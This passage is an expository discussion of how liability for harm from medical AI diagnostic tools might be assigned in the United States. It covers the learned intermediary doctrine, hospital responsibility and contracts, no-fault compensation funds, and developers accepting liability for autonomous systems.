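American law makes claims against developers harder. Courts have not always treated software as a product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the physician. If courts applied this doctrine to AI, a developer might argue that an explanation such as a heatmap counted as a warning to the physician, even if few physicians would have understood it.

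Another proposal is to make hospitals responsible for harm from the systems they choose. Hospitals can test a system, compare its accuracy on different machines and give physicians more time, none of which an individual physician can usually do. Hospitals can already be liable for their employees' negligence, but many American physicians who work in hospitals are not employees. Mello and Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), advise hospitals to negotiate over who pays when a system fails, because developers' contracts may otherwise shift the cost to the hospital. Kelly's proposal that developers promise a certain level of performance would fit with such contracts, since a broken promise could trigger payment. But large hospitals have more bargaining power than small ones, and a private contract doesn't necessarily help the patient.

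Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) consider several options in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, including changes to the standard of care, insurance and no-fault compensation. The United States already has a no-fault programme for some vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI could compensate patients who received a wrong diagnosis from a system that was working as promised, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. But if every developer paid the same fee, careful developers would subsidize careless ones. Basing the fee on each system's record of errors would reduce this problem, if hospitals reported them.

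Developers have sometimes accepted liability when no clinician checks the result. The company now called Digital Diagnostics, which sells a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own, has said it takes responsibility for the diagnoses. The American Medical Association also holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance. Neither position extends to software that leaves the final decision to a physician. A developer who wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to keep a physician in the process, even one who has little chance of catching the system's mistakes.
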